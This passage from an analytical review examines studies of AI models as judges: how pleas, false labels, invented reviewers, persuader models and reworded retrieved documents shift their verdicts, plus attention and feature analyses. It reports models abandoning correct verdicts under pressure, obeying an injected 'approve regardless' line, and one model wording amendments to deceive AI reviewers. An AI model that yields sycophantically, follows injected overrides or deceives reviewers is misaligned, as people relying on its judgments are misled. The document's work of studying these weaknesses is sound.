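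Stronger pleas, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to sway the decision, raised approvals by 0.6 points, again within the margin of error. The paper also reports that 43% of paired answers differed in this test, which seems to contradict the small change in approvals. The most likely explanation is that the analysis paired answers from different cases. If about a third of all answers are approvals, random pairing would make about 45% of pairs differ (2 × 0.34 × 0.66).

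In an additional set of five immigration cases, pleas raised approvals by 0.8 points, a small but statistically clear effect. Nearly all of it came from Llama 3 8B, whose approvals rose by 6.1 points. Accounts of torture and persecution had no effect on any model in a case where the applicant had missed the deadline for claiming asylum.

### A hundred times steadier than people?

Chun and Elkins compare their result with human framing effects using Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

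h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

If an official normally approves 35% of applications, framing with an effect size (h) of 0.3 raises the rate to 50%, and an h of 0.8 raises it to 74%. Chun and Elkins put the effect on humans between 0.3 and 0.8 and the effect on models at 0.003, about a hundredth of the low end of the human range.

However, the human figures come from other tasks. One source is a review of 136 studies of risky choices, and another is a review of 48 studies in which jurors were told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Nobody asked people to decide the nine cases that the models decided, and a loan officer who only had to compare 672 with 680 might ignore the letter too.

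The juror studies are the closest match, but excluded evidence, such as an improperly obtained confession, may well bear on the defendant's guilt. A juror who can't put it out of mind is responding to information, whereas Chun and Elkins wrote their pleas to contain none. They acknowledge that the most important next step is to study people deciding the same cases. Until someone does, the hundredfold gap is a loose comparison.

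The cases also gave framing few opportunities to affect decisions. The rules already required approval in three of the nine, so a plea for leniency could change the outcome in only six. The models approved about a third of the cases overall, as the rules required, which suggests that few decisions were close. The study is convincing evidence that a sad story doesn't make a model misjudge whether one number is larger than another, but it is much weaker evidence about decisions that require weighing competing considerations.

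### Forty percent of an assignment

Three borderline cases tested the models a little further. In the first, a loan applicant only just met every threshold, and the models approved the loan every time, with or without a plea. This case hardly tested judgment, because the thresholds still determined the answer.

In the second, the rules required a draft showing "substantial progress", and the student had finished 40% of the work. The plea raised approvals by 8.2 points on average, the largest shift in any of the case types, but the margin of error was nearly 10 points either way, so this could be chance. Approvals rose by 50 points for Llama 3 8B and by 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast, while they fell slightly on average across the other six models. Each model answered each version only 20 times, so the figures for individual models are rough.

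The third case was a patient with intermittent confusion whose readings were just inside the limits. The models gave this patient priority 74% of the time, so the case was evidently not clear-cut for them, yet the plea made no difference. The plea may have had an effect in the other vague case, but two cases are too few to show how vagueness changes a plea's effect.

### A sympathetic defendant

Courts also have rules, but judges often have to work out how those rules apply. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case, a real one from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (as they explain in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). They varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same legal question.

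Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an experiment from an earlier study of 31 US federal judges. The model's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, whereas the judges had been influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. Students in the earlier study had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

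This comparison is fairer than the one in the loan study because people and the model decided the same appeal. But it is also small. With two factors and 31 judges, only about eight judges saw each version of the case. Whether the judges or the model did better is also debatable. A Washington Post column, reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' response to legally irrelevant facts could be a weakness or a kind of wisdom.

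GPT-4o dates from 2024. The newer models that Chun and Elkins tested ignored emotional appeals as well, but on far simpler cases.

Judges are supposed to follow precedent, so GPT-4o's response to it isn't a flaw. But in a real dispute, each side chooses which earlier rulings to cite and argues that they fit. A judge that ignores the defendant's suffering but relies heavily on precedent might be easy to sway with a selective list of accurate citations. Posner and Saran's experiment didn't test this.

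### Naming the author of an opinion

A model asked how far it agrees with a political statement has to supply its own standard, whereas loans and appeals come with rules. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 social, political and health topics. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements on a scale from 0% to 100%.

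Each model rated each statement ten times, once with no source and once under each of nine attributions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Four attributions were to people: "a person", or a person from France, China or the United States. The other five were to AI models: an unspecified model, or one of the four by name.

When no source was named, the average rating was above 90% no matter which model wrote the statements and which model rated them. The ratings were high partly because language models tend to write moderate statements that other language models accept. Because the ratings started so high, naming a source could lower them much more than it could raise them.

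Most attributions had little effect on ratings. Naming an AI model as the author changed the average by less than one point. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" had the largest effect. Across all topics, it lowered the average rating from DeepSeek Reasoner, the only one of the four models developed in China, by 6.2 points. On politics and international relations, DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5, which was not statistically significant.

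The effect of an author's stated nationality depended on the topic. DeepSeek Reasoner rated statements on the war in Gaza about one point higher when they were attributed to a Chinese author. On environmental topics, the Chinese attribution had no visible effect. On healthcare, statements attributed to American authors received lower ratings, particularly from Grok 2.

DeepSeek Reasoner scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare 95%, but 0% when it was attributed to an American, because the proposal did not match the American system.

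Germani and Spitale argue that the models adopt the view they expect from the supposed author and judge the statement against it. If so, once the author was named, the models were rating whether the statement was typical of someone from that country instead of whether it was right. An author's nationality could justify a small adjustment, for example if it clarified which healthcare system the statement was about, but not a drop from 95% to 0% on a general claim about public healthcare.

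The instruction to rate agreement probably made this easier, because it gave no criteria for agreement. But Germani and Spitale did not compare it with a more precise instruction. All four models also date from early 2025 or before.

### Security plans under a false name

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, studied how AI judges choose the plan that best protects a network on a limited budget, which is almost exactly the kind of decision this subject began with. They used newer models as judges (ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.1). The judges compared plans for seven networks, each with a map of the steps an attacker could take and the security measures that could block each step.

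Malacaria and Zhang define the risk of a plan as the attacker's chance of success along the best remaining route:

R = max over routes of (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Here each p is the attacker's chance of getting past one step. Suppose a database has two routes in, and each of two measures cuts the attacker's chance at one step from 100% to 10%. Putting both measures on the first route lowers the chance there to 1% but leaves the second route open, so the overall risk is still 100%. Putting one on each route lowers the risk to 10%. A plan can therefore contain effective measures and still not reduce the risk.

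A solver found the plan with the lowest risk for each network and budget. The researchers also built a deliberately poor plan that spent at least 80% of the budget but left the attacker with a high chance of success. Four language models and two simple rules of thumb produced six more plans. The solver used numbers for the effectiveness of each measure, but the judges saw only high, medium or low, so they couldn't have calculated the exact optimum. Small differences from the solver's ranking are therefore weak evidence of error, but a high grade for the poor plan is a clear mistake.

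Malacaria and Zhang first replaced the definition of risk in the instructions with a request to consider each plan's strengths and weaknesses, including the effectiveness of its measures, value for money and coverage. They then also asked for numerical scores instead of verbal grades. They tested the effect of naming the poor plan "optimal defender" under each set of instructions. In the table, verbal grades run from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent).

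| Instructions | True optimum, unlabelled | Poor plan, unlabelled | Poor plan called "optimal" | Share of cases where it outscored the true optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk defined, verbal grades | 4.82 | 1.76 | 3.44 | 26% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, verbal grades | 4.59 | 2.17 | 4.40 | 43% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, numerical scores | 4.74 | 3.32 | 5.30 | 71% |

The name raised the poor plan's score by fairly similar amounts under the three sets of instructions (1.68, 2.23 and 1.98 points). The gap the poor plan had to close changed much more, shrinking from 3.06 points to 2.42 and then to 1.42. Defining risk thus seems to have protected the judges mainly by helping them see how bad the plan was, and much less by making them ignore the name.

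The shares in the last column compare the poor plan's score with the score the true optimum received in a separate run, in which no plan had a suggestive name. The judges graded plans relative to one another, so the optimum might have scored differently beside a plan called "optimal". The third set of instructions also left out the earlier request to use a wide range of grades, so the narrower gap can't be attributed to numbers alone.

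A judge could reasonably take a false name like "optimal defender" on a poor plan as a sign that an optimiser had produced it, but the judges also had the network map and could see which routes the plan left open. The name affected good plans too. The true optimum gained 0.98 points when it was called "optimal" and lost 0.44 when it was called "poor". These names mattered because they praised or criticised the plan. Swapping the names of the AI models that had written the plans made no difference, on average, to how judges graded plans labelled with their own name.

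The instructions had a smaller effect on unlabelled plans. The true optimum came first when the instructions defined risk. Gemini's plan came first under the other two sets, but only by 0.06 and 0.07 points, which is too little to show that the instructions changed which plan the judges rated best.

The score changed more clearly for a plan that bought the most effective measures regardless of where an attacker might go, rising from 3.55 to 3.92 and then to 4.55. This may be a sensible response, since the new instructions listed the measures' effectiveness first among the things to consider. Something similar happened with a network of shop payment terminals. When the judges gave numerical scores, they all preferred a plan built around encrypting card data. Encryption is a well-regarded defence in practice, but the plan covered the mapped routes less well. The judges seem to have drawn on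 general knowledge of the field, and whether that was a mistake depends on how far one trusts the map.

### Amendments that hide whom they benefit

Wording can also hide the fact a judge most needs. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2025) had a language model act as a corporate lobbyist. It proposed amendments to real bills to benefit a particular company, and worded them so that a reader wouldn't identify the company. Other language models then tried to identify it.

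The lobbyist often hid the beneficiary from strong AI reviewers. Revising its phrasing raised the rate of successful deception by up to 40 percentage points, though this maximum gain doesn't show how often the reviewers were right. Human evaluators broadly confirmed that the revised amendments still served the company's interests. This matters because an amendment that no longer helped anyone would be easy to pass off as neutral.

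As in the tests where authors tailored descriptions of code to an AI reviewer, revision made the deception more effective. But here the work under review is the wording of the amendment, so the reviewer has no separate slanted description to check against it. The reviewer has to infer from the wording who would gain, which requires knowledge of the companies that the bill affects.

### Does a written rule work like a checker?

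Judges hardly reacted to pleas when thresholds settled the case, but reacted strongly to names when the instructions were loose. Written rules may protect a judge, but that is mostly an inference across studies that also differ in other ways. A plea gives no reason to think that a credit score is higher than it is, whereas calling a plan "optimal" means that it is good. Chun and Elkins also kept the thresholds in place throughout and removed only the clauses about personal stories, so their experiment can't show how much the thresholds contributed.

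Medical studies show a similar contrast. Models that followed written triage limits ignored patients' distress, but *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that simulated patients with mistaken beliefs led models towards errors that matched those beliefs. Advanced models were vulnerable, though weaker ones did much worse. The contrast could arise because a consultation has no simple threshold to apply, because it is a conversation, or because the patient's account is part of the evidence.

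The security study comes closest to a direct test, because it had the same judges grade the same plans with and without a defined criterion. The criterion helped, but the judges applied it much less reliably than a solver, which applies the definition of risk correctly whatever the size of the network. The rank correlation between the judges' grades and the calculated risk, where −1 would be perfect agreement, weakened from −0.87 on the smallest network to −0.27 on the largest.

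A judge also needs the facts that a rule applies to. When Malacaria and Zhang withheld the network map and gave the security measures neutral names, the judges came to prefer the plan that simply bought the most effective measures. They scored it 5.42, against 4.31 for the true optimum. Likewise, a rule against amendments that favour a single company would do little to help a reviewer that can't tell which company benefits.

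Most judges also obey a direct order to disregard their rules. When Chun and Elkins placed a one-line order to approve regardless ahead of the rules, approvals rose from 34% to 85%. Seven of the eight models largely obeyed the order, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored it. The order is a command rather than framing, so this result doesn't undermine the finding about pleas, but it shows that most of the models followed the rules only as long as nothing in the prompt contradicted them.

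A strict rule may still fail to protect a judge from framing. Mathematics is stricter than any lending policy, yet persuasive phrases raised judges' scores for wrong solutions. How easily the judge can see whether a rule is met seems to matter more than how strict the rule is. That would fit the finding that framing had less effect on the detection of code flaws when they had a visible signature than when they took reasoning to find.

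More detailed rules can make verdicts more predictable. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, AI grading comes closer to a particular professor's approach when the marking scheme is more structured. But a detailed scheme passes on that professor's preferences along with the standards, so a closer match doesn't necessarily mean the grades are right.

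If visibility is what protects a judge, rules help most with decisions that least need an AI judge, such as comparing a credit score with 680, which a program can do. People turn to an AI judge to decide whether 40% of an assignment is "substantial progress", or whether a company can tolerate three open weaknesses. In those cases the rule leaves the difficult part of the decision to the judge.

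## Does casting doubt make an AI judge abandon a correct verdict?

Suppose an AI judge decides that the company can accept the risk from its three open weaknesses, and someone objects. The objection may be a bare challenge, such as "are you sure?" It may be an argument that only rearranges what the judge has already read. Or it may be a real correction, such as pointing out that the judge missed that one of the weaknesses lets an attacker reach the customer database.

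Corrections usually come as arguments, and an AI judge can easily mistake a bad argument for a good one. It can tell them apart only by checking whether the point is true and whether it matters to the verdict. A challenge that gives no reason leaves the judge nothing to check, and is evidence of a mistake only if people send such challenges more often when the judge is wrong.

### When should a judge change its mind?

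In an invented example, a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 plans and gets 80 right. An informed reviewer objects to 16 of the 20 wrong verdicts and to 8 of the 80 right ones. Someone else objects to all 100. The table shows how many verdicts are right afterwards.

| How the judge responds to objections | After the informed reviewer's 24 objections | After objections to all 100 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
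| Never yields | 80 | 80 |
| Always yields | 88 | 20 |
| Gives up 75% of wrong verdicts and 25% of right ones | 90 | 75 |

The judge that never yields keeps 16 errors that the reviewer pointed out, and does worse here than a judge that always yields. The discerning judge does best with the informed reviewer, but it still loses accuracy when someone challenges every verdict. How often a judge should change its verdict therefore depends on who is objecting and how often the judge was right to begin with.

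If the judge knows how reliable an adviser is, there is an exact rule. Let c be the judge's confidence in its verdict and q the adviser's chance of being right. If the adviser disagrees, and its errors are independent of the judge's, the odds that the verdict is right become:

c/(1 − c) × (1 − q)/q

These odds fall below 1 only when q is greater than c. So a judge that is 80% confident should reverse its verdict when an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees, but not when the adviser is right 70% of the time.

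### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to criticism

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested models against this standard. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, asking it to choose between two latitudes for a city. They invented a second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and either told Gemma that this model agreed or disagreed with its choice or withheld the model's answer. They also either left Gemma's first answer in view or hid it behind the letters "xx".

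When the other model disagreed, Gemma changed 39.2% of its answers if it could see them and 85.0% if they were hidden. In a separate test with odd and even numbers, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted but only 8.8% of its own, so it wasn't just copying the answer it saw.

Gemma also gave criticism too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule requires, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. It usually switched to an opposing adviser's answer even when the adviser was only 50% accurate, unless its initial confidence was above 77%. With advisers who were 60% and 70% accurate, it usually switched when its initial confidence was below 92% and 96%, respectively. Under the rule, it should have switched only below 60% and 70%.

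When the first answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled out. Gemma's confidence after opposing advice was about 9 percentage points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. A larger Gemma model and GPT-4o also showed both errors. A judge can therefore look balanced because it makes two opposite errors, and changing the format to remove one could make its verdicts worse.

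### Nine judges under rising pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, is the broadest test of how AI judges respond to objections. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged whether responses were safe, whether texts were toxic, whether an AI had written a passage, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. There were seven such questions, each with a yes-or-no and a five-point version, for a total of 14 tasks.

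The study's main measure, the wiggle rate, is how often the judge changes its first verdict after seeing new wording. On the five-point scale, only moves of two points or more count as changes. The researchers repeated each kind of pressure over ten turns.

| Pressure | Yes-or-no verdicts changed, first turn / tenth turn | Five-point verdicts changed, first turn / tenth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt, with no reason | 14.0% / 26.7% | 0.5% / 12.3% |
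| A counterargument | 19.4% / 24.0% | 5.8% / 10.0% |
| A counterargument credited to an expert | 21.5% / 26.0% | 6.2% / 12.7% |
| Three reviewers who all disagree, with an argument each | 32.3% / 43.5% | 22.0% / 39.6% |
| These four in random order | 21.7% / 37.1% | 8.5% / 23.7% |
| Another model that adapts its arguments to the judge's replies | 30.5% / 54.5% | 10.2% / 44.5% |

When the researchers reran the same prompt, about 6% of yes-or-no verdicts changed, so chance explains less than half of the effect of a single bare challenge. After ten turns, bare doubt had changed about as many verdicts as a counterargument. Crediting the argument to an expert added only two or three points. Most of the judges that changed their verdicts under these mild tactics did so early, and repetition added little on yes-or-no verdicts except when the judge faced only bare doubt.

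The claim about three reviewers was much more effective, but it also came with three arguments instead of one, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the reviewers themselves. Reversing a verdict in response may be reasonable. If a judge is 90% confident and three independent reviewers, each right 70% of the time, all disagree, the odds that the judge is right fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.7 to 1, and it should reverse its verdict. The judges' mistake was accepting that the reviewers existed, when the researchers had made them up, so the test measures resistance to false testimony as much as resistance to doubt.

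The summary of *Jagged Judges* gives higher figures, with verdicts changing 25% to 71% of the time under scripted pressure and 62% to 91% under an AI persuader. Both ranges show how the average across judges varied by task. The scripted range matches the yes-or-no tasks under the claim about three reviewers, which was the strongest scripted tactic. The persuader range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models changed it, while a single persuader changed about half of the verdicts.

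The researchers also deliberately chose borderline items. On a random sample from one safety collection, scripted pressure changed 12% to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline items. The persuaders did just as well on the random sample as on the borderline items, changing about 70% of verdicts, again counting a verdict as changed if any of the three succeeded.

Disagreement between the nine judges' first verdicts was the best predictor of which items would flip. Human disagreement also made a difference on one safety task, where the claim about three reviewers changed 37.0% of yes-or-no verdicts when human annotators had been split and 26.6% when they had been unanimous. Changes are therefore likely to be more common on open tasks, where people often disagree, but ambiguity doesn't explain all of them.

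### The same judge on different tasks

How often a judge kept its verdicts under pressure depended heavily on what it was judging. The table below shows the share of yes-or-no verdicts that six of the judges kept, averaged over the six kinds of pressure.

| Judge | Toxic texts | Unsafe responses (WildGuard) | Hedged political answers | AI-written passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 63% | 34% | 10% |
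| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 80% | 89% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 40% | 13% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 56% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 92% | 83% | 83% | 52% |

Most judges abandoned correct verdicts most often when asked whether an AI had written a passage, a question they could answer only from style. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, was firmer on that question than on any other yes-or-no task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about equally steady when judging toxic texts, but on hedging one kept 89% of its verdicts and the other 13%.

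A judge's consistency without pressure was also a poor predictor of its consistency under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine judges when nobody challenged it, but changed about 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. On the yes-or-no hedging task, identical reruns changed only 0.1% of verdicts, while the claim about three reviewers changed 54%.

Some of the changed verdicts on the hedging task may have been fair corrections. The instructions counted an answer as hedged if it included caveats that qualified its position, so an objector could point to a real caveat that the judge had overlooked. Nearly nine in ten of the changed yes-or-no verdicts went from "not hedged" to "hedged". Without an answer key, it's impossible to tell how many of these changes corrected a mistake and how many abandoned a correct verdict.

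The form of the verdict also affected which way judges moved. On a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, 63% of the yes-or-no verdicts that changed after the claim about three reviewers moved towards "harmful", compared with 39% of the five-point verdicts that changed. An organisation's choice of scale may therefore affect which kind of mistake an objector can most easily cause.

### How many of the abandoned verdicts were right?

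Five of the six datasets had answer keys. When judges changed their verdicts, they moved away from the correct answer between 56% and 63% of the time under scripted pressure and 70% of the time under the AI persuaders. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the judges' sycophancy consistently outweighed any accurate reassessment.

That conclusion depends on how often the judges were right at the start. The discerning judge in the invented example above gave up wrong verdicts three times as readily as right ones. But when someone challenged all 100 verdicts, it made 20 changes for the worse and 15 for the better, so 57% of its changes were harmful. This happens because a judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts to lose. The reported shares could therefore have come from judges that responded partly to the merits or from judges that yielded indiscriminately.

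Pressure lowers accuracy in either case. If a persuader changes half of a judge's yes-or-no verdicts and 70% of the changes are for the worse, accuracy falls by 20 points. Of the 60 combinations of data, scale and pressure, three showed significantly more corrections than errors. The study counts the other 57 as harmful, including those where the difference may have been too small to detect, so the claim that pressure did harm almost everywhere is too strong.

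### The same rebuttal, from a user or on a list

Kim and Khashabi (*Challenging the Evaluator*, 2025) measured how often models gave up right answers and, separately, how often they gave up wrong ones. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered multiple-choice questions. For each model, the researchers gathered questions on which another model had disagreed with it, so that about half of its answers were right. Whenever the model was wrong, the other model's answer was correct.

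The model then received the rival answer and its full reasoning, either as a reply from a user or next to its original answer. In the second case, the model had to pick the more accurate of the two answers.

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came from a user than in the comparison, though the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1 gave up 23.5% of its correct answers to a user and 13.4% in the comparison. Llama 4 Maverick gave up 49.6% and 25.7%. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, giving up 26.8% to a user and 35.7% in the comparison. Gemma tends to keep visible answers, which would suggest that models change their answers less in a conversation. For most of these models, something about a user's objection seems to outweigh that tendency.

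Kim and Khashabi also tried shorter replies. The last column below, calculated from their averages, gives the starting accuracy at which a challenge corrects as many answers as it spoils. A model that starts above this level loses accuracy if someone challenges all its answers.

| How the rival answer arrived | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers given up | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
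| Side by side, for comparison | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| User's reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 60% |
| User's reply in formal wording, answer only | 16% | 32% | 66% |
| "Are you sure?" plus the rival answer | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| Flat statement of what the answer should be | 76% | 93% | 55% |

In every version, the models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. But at the rates for full reasoning, if a judge starts out 70% right, 61% of its changes would be from right to wrong, about the same share as in *Jagged Judges*. So the two studies may describe similar behaviour, although one looks encouraging and the other alarming.

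The models adopted the rival answer 24% of the time when it came in the formal reply and 85% of the time when it came in the flat statement, though neither message offered anything beyond the answer itself. The formal reply asked the models to weigh the answer against their earlier analysis, while the flat statement may have sounded like an instruction. Some of the models may therefore have been obeying the user rather than changing their assessment.

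Kim and Khashabi describe the comparison format as the best for correcting errors, with a net gain of 24.6%. That figure is the rate of giving up wrong answers minus the rate of giving up correct ones. Only half of the first answers were wrong, so accuracy rose by about 12 points. This was still a larger gain than any kind of user reply produced on this sample.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) also found that persuasion could both correct and mislead GPT-4o. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the model's initial accuracy was 56%. After three rounds of persuasion towards the right answer, it corrected 85% of its errors, and its accuracy rose to 94%. After three rounds of misleading persuasion, it gave up 51% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell to 27%. Making the model stubborn enough to prevent these losses would also prevent the gains. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting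 and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) makes the same point, and trains models to resist misleading persuasion while accepting helpful persuasion.

### Four styles of pressure

An objector can also pressure a model without giving any argument. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four styles of pressure, in which the user gave orders, belittled the model, made future approval depend on the answer, or insisted that the model treat the user's version of reality as true. They turned each style on or off independently and used a system instruction that favoured either truth or pleasing the user, which made 32 combinations. Six models answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of about 30,000. To measure whether the models yielded, the user also suggested a wrong answer.

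Insisting on the user's version of reality had by far the most consistent effect. Converted to odds ratios, the study's regression results show that it multiplied the odds of yielding by 3.4 to 4.9 for the three small open models, by about 1.6 for Qwen3-Max and by roughly 109 for GPT-5. The effect was not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A factor of 109 would raise a 1% chance of yielding to 52%, but it could mean few extra errors if GPT-5 almost never yielded otherwise.

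However, this style required the model to leave out contradicting facts and answer as if the user were right. A model that then picks the user's wrong answer is following an instruction, much like the judges that approved loans when a line in the prompt required it, and may not have lost confidence in the right answer.

The effects of the other styles varied by model. Giving orders multiplied GPT-5's odds of yielding by almost 7, but roughly halved those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Belittling the model significantly affected yielding only in GPT-5. According to the study's summary, open models are more vulnerable than proprietary ones, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5, a proprietary model, showing the largest effects. The study used question-answering tasks, so its results are only indirect evidence about judges.

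### Hesitant and hasty documents

Doubt can also reach an AI agent through the documents it reads. Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, rewrote one of the five documents an agent retrieved to sound either very hesitant or completely certain, while keeping its names, dates and places.

In the simplest type of agent, the hesitant version barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions that require combining several facts (83%, down from 84%), but the agent used about twice as much text to reach its answers (4,300 tokens, up from 2,100). A type of agent that reviews its own progress used almost three times as much. The hasty version lowered accuracy more for Qwen3-32B, an open model, which fell from 72% to 55% on a claim-checking task in the simplest agent while using slightly less text.

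The results suggest that doubt makes an agent do more work and that false certainty makes it less accurate, but the published experiments test each tone on a different model and task. The numbers are also provisional, because the paper's appendix describes the experiments as not yet final.

The rewriting also changed more than tone. One hesitant passage said that the primary documentation on a film director was fragmentary, which is a claim about the evidence and may be false. If an agent believes that claim, it has good reason to search again. The agent in this experiment could do so, and it usually still reached the right answer. A judge that has already read everything available can't settle a doubt by searching again.

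## Is capture of attention the explanation?

One proposed explanation for these shifts is that a striking remark draws a language model's attention away from the rest of its input. Attention here means the operation by which a model weighs the earlier words of its input when it computes the next step. bigsnarfdude, the blogger whose AI agents steered one another on a shared message board, argues that vulnerability to such remarks is built into every current model.

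### From scores to shares

When a judge is about to write its verdict, the model gives each earlier word a score for its relevance to that step. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into shares:

share of item i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here s is an item's score and e is about 2.718. The shares add up to one, so one item's share can rise only if others fall. The model then combines the information at each word in proportion to that word's share.

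Suppose a judge has read three facts about a security plan, and treat each passage as a single item. Two of the facts are important and score 2 each, and the third is minor and scores 0. Since e² is about 7.4 and e⁰ is 1, they get 47%, 47% and 6% of the attention. If a remark that scores 2.5 is added, it takes 44% of the attention and cuts the two important facts to 26% each.

A head is the part of a model that does one such calculation. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, each computing its own scores, and a model has dozens of layers. Between the attention steps, feed-forward layers process the information at each word separately.

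The capture hypothesis is that a salient remark draws so much attention away from the other facts that they no longer affect the answer. In a post deriving the attention formula, bigsnarfdude (2026) gives nine facts a score of 4 each and the misleading message a score of 15. The message then gets 99.98% of the attention, and bigsnarfdude concludes that the model can't see the facts. But bigsnarfdude also notes that these scores are illustrative and don't come from a real attention head. If the message scored 4.5 instead, it would get only 15% of the attention.

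### What the arithmetic leaves open

Any added text takes a share of attention, whether or not it misleads. A dull fourth passage that scored 2 would cut the two important facts' share from 47% to 32%. The emotional pleas added to loan applications must have taken some attention too, yet they hardly changed any decisions. So drawing some attention away from the important facts is not enough to change a verdict.

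Within a single head, the remark also cuts every other passage's share of attention by the same proportion. The two important facts still have equal shares, and each still has about seven times the share of the minor one. This loss of attention can make all the evidence count for less, but it can't by itself make a judge favour the alarming facts over the reassuring ones. To do that, the remark would have to contribute information of its own or change the scores in later layers.

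A fact that loses attention in one head may keep it in another. The model can also draw on words that come after the fact, which may already contain information from it. In the usual design, each word draws only on earlier ones, so a remark at the end of a document can't change how the model processed the facts before it.

A rival explanation is that the judge reads the remark as a claim and takes it into account, in which case the problem is the information the remark adds. Both explanations involve attention, because information passes from one word to another in these models only through attention. Showing that a judge attends to a remark therefore does not show that the remark worked by drawing attention away from other facts.

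### Features inside Gemma 3

bigsnarfdude tried to observe the starvation directly in Google's Gemma 3. A model's activity at each word is a long list of numbers. It is hard to read because, as Google PAIR explains, a single number may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, which describes the autoencoders used here, gives the first step as:

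f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the model's activity, W and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that leaves most of the results at zero. A decoder then approximates x from the few that remain. Each remaining result is a feature, which often corresponds to a recognisable concept. People usually name a feature after the text that activates it, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

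bigsnarfdude (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 results showing that all three solution branches of the differential equation worked equally well. The model then read either balanced messages from colleagues or messages that played down the negative branch. At layer 22, the number of active features fell from 138 to 116 after the first slanted message and later to 107. With balanced messages, it rose to 162.

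The count could fall without the model losing anything, because a conversation that narrows to one branch may involve fewer concepts. bigsnarfdude concedes that ordinary changes of topic also lower the count. The post's argument therefore rests more on three particular features, which switched off after the first slanted message and which bigsnarfdude takes to represent understanding of the negative branch.

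The answers to the post's follow-up questions cast doubt on that label. When bigsnarfdude asked an open question about priorities, the three features recovered to 44% of their earlier level, but the model didn't mention the negative branch. When four more direct questions led it to discuss the branch, the features were at 1% to 29%. bigsnarfdude concludes that the model was producing words without understanding. A simpler explanation is that the three features represented something else, since they were least active when the model was talking about what they supposedly encoded.

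The "awareness" features, which bigsnarfdude says detect manipulation, have a similar problem. The same post also says the features that appeared after the slanted message show a shift towards handling a warning about instability. A feature that responds to warnings would activate here whether or not the model had noticed any manipulation.

### Posts that contradict each other

Two other posts from April 2026, *Good Science with Suppression* and bigsnarfdude (2026), report the results of bigsnarfdude's interventions in the model. The second describes a "Groot effect", named after a film character who can say only one sentence. The largest model wrote that a colleague was steering it away from the negative branch, while its task features stayed 86% below their normal level. The two posts' results differ on almost every measurement they share.

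| Measurement | *Good Science with Suppression* | "Groot effect" post |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in task features | 56% | 79% in the 4B model |
| Recovery when attention to the message is blocked | 10% | None |
| Recovery when activity from a clean run is copied in | 20.9% at layer 22 | None at any of 26 layers |
| Recovery when "awareness" features are removed | 30.2% | 8% in the 4B model, 5.7% in the 12B model |
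| What bigsnarfdude infers from that recovery | Awareness competes with the task | Awareness and the task are independent |
| Models without instruction training | Equally vulnerable | Protected |

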